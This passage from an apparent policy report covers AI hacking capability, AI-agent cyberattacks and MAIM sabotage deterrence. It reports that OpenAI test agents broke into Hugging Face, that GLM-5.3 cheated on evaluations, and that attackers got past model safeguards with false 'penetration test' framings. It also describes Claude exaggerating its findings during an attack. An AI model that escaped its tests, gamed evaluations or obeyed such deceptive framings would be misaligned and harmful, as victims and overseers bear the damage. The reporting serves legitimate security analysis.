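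These lags are also measured against earlier models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, meaning that it matched a model from February. No open model had yet matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict when one would. Two open models are a small sample for concluding that the gap is narrowing. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

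DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude. An attacker could make nearly 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four months after Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues answered AISI's open question, reporting that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

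Anthropic competes with Z.ai and accuses it of distillation, so its claims need independent support. CAISI provided some on 17 September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai also advertised the model's hacking ability. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at detecting flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. It did much worse at exploiting them, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78 for Mythos 5, and completing 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test against 247 for Mythos 5.

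Z.ai had therefore come close to the model Anthropic held back in April, but not to Anthropic's best model in August. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the right verb, but even "nears" may overstate GLM-5.3's ability, because a model can score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

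### The South Korean banks

A model that does well in tests may still be of little use to criminals. In June 2026 a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI at scale.

At the end of September, news emerged of a series of break-ins at South Korean banks. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers. Regulators found no evidence that the attackers had obtained account or card numbers.

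Customers seem to have been alarmed anyway. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3 percent in 11 days, from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won. Some of that drop may be normal end-of-quarter movement.

CrowdStrike, an American company that sells protection against such attacks, recovered settings files and session histories from servers the attacker had used. The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese engineer published for testing a network's defences. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its work to whichever model the user connects. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly connected DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's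 programming tool.

The evidence about the tools is fairly firm because it comes from the attacker's own files, although CrowdStrike is the only company to have described them. It is less clear how many of the 16 break-ins involved these tools. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some attacks. In mid-October, regulators were still investigating whether one group was responsible for all the attacks.

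The attacker's identity is much less certain. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, because the tool and some of the prompts were Chinese. But anyone can download the tool, ARTEX, and CrowdStrike didn't link the attacker to any government. The files also contained a request for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) notes that the person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the case. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the ministry was not familiar with it and that China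 opposes hacking.

The attacker probably never downloaded DeepSeek's open weights, though American politicians have used the case as a warning about them. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached the model through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), an unsigned article that relays reporting by the security site BleepingComputer. If so, whoever hosted the model could have noticed the attack and closed the account. The developer of Grok 4.6, a closed American model, had the same opportunity. CrowdStrike also says the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, but it isn't certain that an Anthropic model answered, because Claude Code can run other companies' models.

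### Spies and guarded models

Spies use the same tools as criminals. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an October campaign in which a group that CrowdStrike links to China combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the group targeted more than 200 organisations and gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. No government or victim has publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution.

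Investigators sometimes can't identify the model used in an attack. In July 2026 up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. In *Dark models*, an opinion article about Chinese cyberattacks, Kang Lee (2026) recounts that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test". The Israeli security firm that analysed the attack couldn't determine which model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government agencies but didn't say who was behind the attack.

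A similar lie had worked on Claude a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and made up passwords that didn't work, which hindered the attackers.

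Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic had logs of what the attackers typed, which is better evidence than most investigators get, but it published little that others could use to check the attribution. The case shows that a closed model with some of the industry's better safeguards can still help a capable attacker, but those safeguards also allowed Anthropic to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims.

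Kang Lee argues that Chinese developers don't report attacks that use their models, which makes those attacks harder to trace and stop. The lack of reporting also distorts the public record. Attacks with Claude become known partly because Anthropic looks for them and publishes what it finds, while a developer has no log of a model running on an attacker's own machine. Counting known cases therefore can't show which models attackers use most.

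### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's lapse caused the harm, without any outside attacker. OpenAI has acknowledged this, so responsibility isn't in dispute.

OpenAI decided how to run and monitor the test. Hugging Face had no say in either decision but had to deal with the break-in, which is a small, real instance of the hazard externality in Gan's model. The incident also shows that withholding a model keeps it from criminals but doesn't protect other companies if it escapes from a test.

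Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Hugging Face then used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against what they call a "rogue OpenAI agent". According to Claims Journal, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal for health statistics a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Insurers are now trying to work out who is liable when an AI system causes a loss by itself.

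### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese open models have also spread to ordinary American businesses. The two House committees' November report followed a seven-month investigation, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere as case studies. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that, according to the committees, the models have spread because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

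Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 conversations a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts. DoorDash counted 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the companies broke the law.

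The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which led Congress to fund a $5 billion removal programme. A model can be harder to trace than network equipment, because companies can rename it and build it into other products, but it may be easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen models through American service providers and had no contract with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba can't switch them off.

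Users of Chinese models depend mostly on future versions. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees cite reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

The committees also worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They cite researchers who found that some models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. CrowdStrike published the best-known result in November 2025. It found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no such subject, but 27 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A normal programming test wouldn't reveal this because its prompts are unlikely to mention Tibet.

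CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws might be an accidental effect of R1's political training, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended them. The effect would matter a great deal to a Tibetan exile group but very little to a food delivery company. R1 is nearly two years old, so the result is a good reason to test current models the same way, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### What open models do for defenders

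Models that help attackers find software flaws can also help the software's owners find them. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and lists them in a public ledger. Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's safeguards but agree that its abilities can help defenders.

Outside tests support a modest version of this claim. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a test by the security company Semgrep, which looked for a common flaw that lets users open other people's records. On a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 got 39 percent, ahead of two versions of Claude Code at 37 and 28 percent. Semgrep's own specialised system scored 53 to 61 percent, so the software built around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

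Open models also reach defenders who can't get access to closed ones. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and a small hospital in Kenya would not have been a priority, but it can download an open model without anyone's permission. Competition also lowers prices, which helps defenders on small budgets as much as attackers.

Defenders and attackers don't benefit equally from a new open model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. How much the model helps each side therefore depends on how quickly people install fixes. Attackers can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, which the House committees say cost about $4,400 for GLM-5.3.

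### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In a hypothetical case, a developer needs one month to write a fix for a newly found flaw, and then half of the users who still lack it install it every two months. If attackers get an equally capable open model after eight months, the middle of AISI's range for most of 2025, 9 percent of users are still exposed. If they get it after five and a half months, the middle of the 2026 range, 21 percent of users are still exposed.

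If users are slower, and half of those still exposed install the fix every six months, then 45 percent remain exposed when the open model arrives after the longer head start, and 59 percent after the shorter one. Losing two and a half months more than doubles the share of quick users who are exposed, but many slow users are exposed either way. A head start therefore helps most with software like a web browser, which its maker can update on millions of machines within days, and least with old systems that nobody maintains.

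South Korea's banks were closer to the second group. When regulators checked 555 financial firms, they found weaknesses at 130. Common problems were missing security updates, poor supervision of systems their manufacturers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The attacker mainly used a cheap DeepSeek model and hardly needed anything like Mythos Preview. Since June, the authorities had been discussing whether to relax rules that separate banks' networks from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI services to find their flaws. They were still considering it in October, when the chairman of the financial regulator told parliament that only AI defences could stop AI attacks.

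A head start for defenders can even hurt people who don't install the fixes it produces. Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and a capable model speeds up the comparison. The fixes resulting from Project Glasswing's 10,000 findings protect people who install them, but attackers can also use them to find flaws in machines that haven't been updated.

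The developer also has to give partners enough time to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's partners had more than four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios reported, but planned to wait only two weeks before publishing the weights. If a fix takes a month to write, even a flaw found on the first day would still be unfixed when the weights were published.

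## Could a race provoke sabotage, and would a single national project help?

A government whose developers fall behind can help them copy the leader or catch up, or it could sabotage the leader's machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to resort to sabotage rather than let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the threat of sabotage could also keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the cold-war idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

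All three have ties to the industry. Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and invests in AI and defence companies. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the US military, and moved to Meta three months after the paper came out.

### From fear to sabotage

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it could soon have weapons that China can't counter. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including China. China therefore has a reason to stop the project either way. The United States can foresee this, and if it expects China to sabotage the project before completion, it has little reason to start. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

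Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A small lead could then become very large. If automated research went ten times as fast, a country with a six-month head start would make five years of progress at today's pace before its rival began.

An attacker would probably begin with mild measures and go further only if they failed. The table follows Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder.

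| Step | What the attacker might do | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read researchers' messages and test results to learn how far a project has got | Nothing, if it goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Use hackers or insiders to corrupt training data or weights | A disappointing model, which engineers might blame on a bug |
| Open cyberattack | Shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | The damage, but perhaps not who caused it |
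| Physical attack | Hit data centres with missiles | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | A broader conflict |

A state could try to protect its project by putting the data centre underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and cooling so many chips there would be very difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to accept that their projects are vulnerable and make the standoff safer. Governments would tell one another what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

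MAIM is thus both a forecast and a proposal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of IAPS, separates the two and estimates how likely the forecast is to hold. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result falls to 15 percent if all three are lowered by ten percentage points and rises to 39 percent if they are raised by ten.

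Games offer some further evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a mathematical model of the US–Chinese race, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But the model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, which makes a bad joint outcome almost certain.

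### Would a lead be that dangerous?

MAIM assumes that superintelligence would let one country dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender can build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect command systems from outside networks. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI gives a country only limited power over a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

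In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr expects very capable AI to arrive in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test the AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make the resulting products. As a result, no single moment would put one country in charge.

These are good reasons to expect less from superintelligence than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they don't rule out a war. Karl Mueller of RAND points out, in the same collection as Fearon, that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that American AI was about to find all their missile submarines, they might attack just as if it were true.

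### Seeing the danger in time

A government has to know what its rival is building if it is to sabotage the right project in time. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but they give only a rough idea of how many chips are inside, as at Huawei's Horinger campus. They also don't show whether those chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and set off a war. They might also miss a new training method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to a report Arnold quotes. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts this with the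 detection of the first Soviet bomb in 1949, when weather aircraft with paper filters caught radioactive particles from it. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave such clear evidence.

Even a spy with full access might not know when to raise the alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were building their own successors without human help. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI is taking over research gradually, so a developer could keep taking small steps, none of which looked worth a war. Developers themselves have trouble judging whether a model has crossed this kind of line, as Anthropic admitted about Claude Opus 4.6.

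Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an unclear threshold can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would lead to a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time for warnings and small acts of sabotage. Their critic David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. An unclear threshold would then be much more dangerous, because there would be no time to clear up a misunderstanding.

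Inspections would make it clearer when a rival had crossed the line that would provoke sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to detect a crossing before it could credibly threaten to attack over one. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can observe both, but enforcing such a line would also delay useful AI.

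Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that this uncertain period is the most dangerous part of the race, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, disagrees in the same collection, arguing that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but governments that fear sabotage have good reason to hide their work.

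### What sabotage could stop

Sabotage would probably slow a project rather than end it. If hackers corrupt a training run, engineers can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit, according to MIRI. MIRI also describes exercises in which players acting as the two governments routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

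Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training still depends on enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or bury, and on a fragile supply of chips. They are right about training today, but once a model exists, its weights fit on a portable drive. The developer can keep copies anywhere, so destroying a data centre would take away computing power but not the model.

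A delay may be enough if the attacker only wants to keep up. If China is six months behind, it can catch up by delaying American developers for six months while continuing its own work. That might satisfy Beijing, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because both countries would still be building it.

The prospect of delay probably wouldn't deter anyone either. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that stops loses its AI programme, which is about all it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Even if racing had a 90 percent chance of ending in sabotage, it would be worthwhile on average if the prize were worth more than nine times what the state would lose, and a government that thinks it is competing for world domination will value the prize much more highly than that. MIRI concludes that the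 threat would have to include punishment beyond the AI project itself, which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to rivals.

### Threats between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to destroy the attacker. AI sabotage doesn't reliably have any of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need them, because it relies on stopping a project in advance rather than on retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

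Mazarr argues that this difference makes MAIM dangerous, and he and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither side could gain by striking first under MAD, so both could wait. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike first and has to watch the other constantly for a sign that it is time to do so.

The comparison with Iran also has an important weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Neither had Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed theirs in 1981 and 2007. Governments held back when the country trying to build a bomb was a great power. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have shown that American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United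 States alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A Chinese missile attack on a data centre in Texas would be far riskier, because the United States already has thousands of nuclear warheads. Even a cyberattack could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that under a 2018 policy, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

The lower steps of the escalation ladder have more precedent. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained access to energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. Hackers with such access could cut the power to a data centre, and the victim might not be sure who had done it. A long, deniable campaign to slow a rival's AI is therefore much easier to imagine than the stable standoff Hendrycks and colleagues hope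 for.

Some critics would rather make sabotage futile. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own data centres so that neither could expect to gain from breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Such protection could prevent a war over a false alarm, but it would also weaken the only check MAIM offers on a government that really was about to lose control of its AI.

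### Spying as reassurance

A government that can read a rival's test results may see that no breakthrough is close, which gives it less reason to attack because of a rumour. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore less troubled by espionage than most writers on AI security, even though it spreads capabilities. Delaney takes the idea furthest, writing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American dash for superintelligence might oppose raising developers' defences to SL5, RAND's highest level, because rivals could no longer monitor their progress.

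Stealing model weights might also calm a rival. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country could get far ahead while others can steal its weights. A reply posted below their essay calls such theft a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But weights are of little use for automated research without chips to run them. If America has seven times as much computing power as China, as Dan Wang estimates, it can run seven copies of the same model for every one in China.

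Leaving AI developers open to foreign spying is a risky way to reassure rivals. Spies who can read a test report may also be able to steal the training method, and the developer can't easily tell which they came for. Arnold expects spying to raise tensions for this reason. Each stolen copy of a model also gives criminals another place to steal it from, possibly a less secure one. It would be better to show rivals how capable a model is while keeping its weights and methods secret, but they would have to trust what they were shown.

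### Merging the developers

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as a sign that many Americans already believe the race has begun. The commission called for long-term government contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, and priority for their supplies, but didn't require the companies to merge.

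Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made a fuller case for a single project that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would bring the leading developers together by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred key researchers to a secure site. He argued that a start-up can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and shouldn't decide how to use it, while a government project would have professional security and a military chain of command. Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI.

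A merger would do most to reduce competition within the United States, because the leading American developers are usually one another's closest competitors. A merged developer would compete only with Chinese developers, and could use several months of its lead for testing. It could also decide not to, since its purpose would be to win the race.

The security benefit is less certain. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their most valuable secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 percent chance, but foreign intelligence services would all concentrate on it. If their extra effort raised the chance to 41 percent, the merger would have made security worse, because a successful thief would get everything. The Manhattan Project had fences, censors and armed guards, yet Klaus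 Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on an American design.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project mainly because they think China would see a huge, secret government effort to build superintelligence as the clearest possible sign of a bid for dominance, and would not wait for it to succeed. The project would also be easier to sabotage because its people and computers would be in fewer places. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

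In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, tentatively concluded that merging a country's AI projects into one would be a bad idea. They found the effects on racing and security unclear. Their main concern was that a single project could give a small group control of the most powerful technology in the country, whereas several competing projects limit what any one of them can do.

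A merger could also remove the kind of check that Anthropic provided when it refused to drop its limits on the US Defense Department's use of Claude. In a government project, individual employees could still refuse, but there would be no separate company to do so. Anthropic's refusal was a weak check because the department had other suppliers. Separate developers can also test one another's models and publish what they find, which a secret project could forbid.

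The case for a merger therefore depends on tighter security than the Manhattan Project achieved and on the hope that a government would use its lead to proceed cautiously. Common security and testing rules could provide some of the same benefits without giving one organisation every leading model.

### How it looks from Beijing

MAIM depends on what Chinese leaders fear, but most Western analysts' accounts of those fears are secondhand. Mazarr reports that, according to most studies, Chinese experts don't expect China to lose suddenly to the United States. They see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing may have little interest in sabotage now, but it could react late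 and in a panic if those doubts proved wrong.

Official statements broadly fit this picture. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should use its "whole-nation system", which directs state and private resources towards national goals, to develop AI, and should emphasise applications. The state coordinates this effort, but Chinese developers remain separate companies and compete fiercely. Three months earlier, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", meaning a large, obvious danger that people ignore. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advise Washington not to provoke it into starting. But there are signs of greater ambition. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that superintelligence was the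 ultimate goal.

China has also reacted to one measure that MAIM's supporters recommend, technology that reports a chip's location. Hendrycks and Khoja list it among the ways to check what rivals are doing. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed requiring it in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors". Nvidia said they didn't. The regulator saw the location technology as a way to spy on Chinese data centres or switch them off.

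## What are governments doing on their own to protect themselves?

Governments have milder options than sabotage. They can make their own developers' work harder to copy, deny a rival the chips it needs, and test models before criminals misuse them. By December 2026 the United States was doing all three, mostly through memoranda and agency rules rather than new laws.

### Making developers harder to copy

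On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memorandum on adversarial distillation, known as NSTM-4. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to developers' complaints. The White House promised to encourage developers to share information with each other, help them detect distillers, and work with them on ways to hold distillers accountable. It didn't specify the penalties, and IAPS criticised the lack of specific mechanisms.

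The memorandum did not visibly deter distillers in its first months. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude, ran from May to July, though better detection may explain some of the increase over earlier counts. The memorandum promised to look into penalties, which gave distillers little to fear.

The penalties would come from the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. It was still a bill in July, and it will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the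 current term ends.

Sanctions might achieve less than the committee hopes. Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to export to it. It still released GLM-5.3, which was more capable at hacking than any other open model CAISI had tested. Sanctions could hurt companies like Alibaba more, because they have large businesses abroad.

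The bill could also affect people it isn't aimed at. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports it but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. CNAS notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open Olmo 3 model. Researchers there need to know which uses of answers from another company's model are legally safe. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects to the whole effort, on much the same grounds as China's commerce ministry did later.

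Governments have done less about spies and hackers. Since 2023 the NSA has run an AI Security Center that publishes advice, and in July 2025 the White House proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats. But no federal law requires American developers to reach a particular security level. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The European Union's AI Act goes further and has required "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The word "adequate" is vague, and more than a year after the requirement took effect, reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

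### Denying China the best chips

The United States began controlling exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. A company that wants to sell covered chips to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since November 2023, it has also needed one to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in most other countries. The bureau repeated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

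During 2026 the US government loosened its rules on selling chips and tightened those on renting them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences to sell certain chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials now judge these applications case by case, and a seller may send China at most half as much of a product as it supplies to American customers. EconoTimes, citing US records, reports approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would provide about eleven times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. But many may be weaker chips, and Beijing has pressed its companies to buy Chinese ones instead.

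TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence for chips going to data centres that could give substantial computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

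Without a licence, these customers can use at most 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on a close variant of the H100 to train its V3 model in 2024. With 760 H100s, the same training would take about five months, and training a frontier model of 2026 would take far longer.

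A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but practical for answering customers' requests. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects Chinese developers to train models at home and serve customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Enforcing the chip rules

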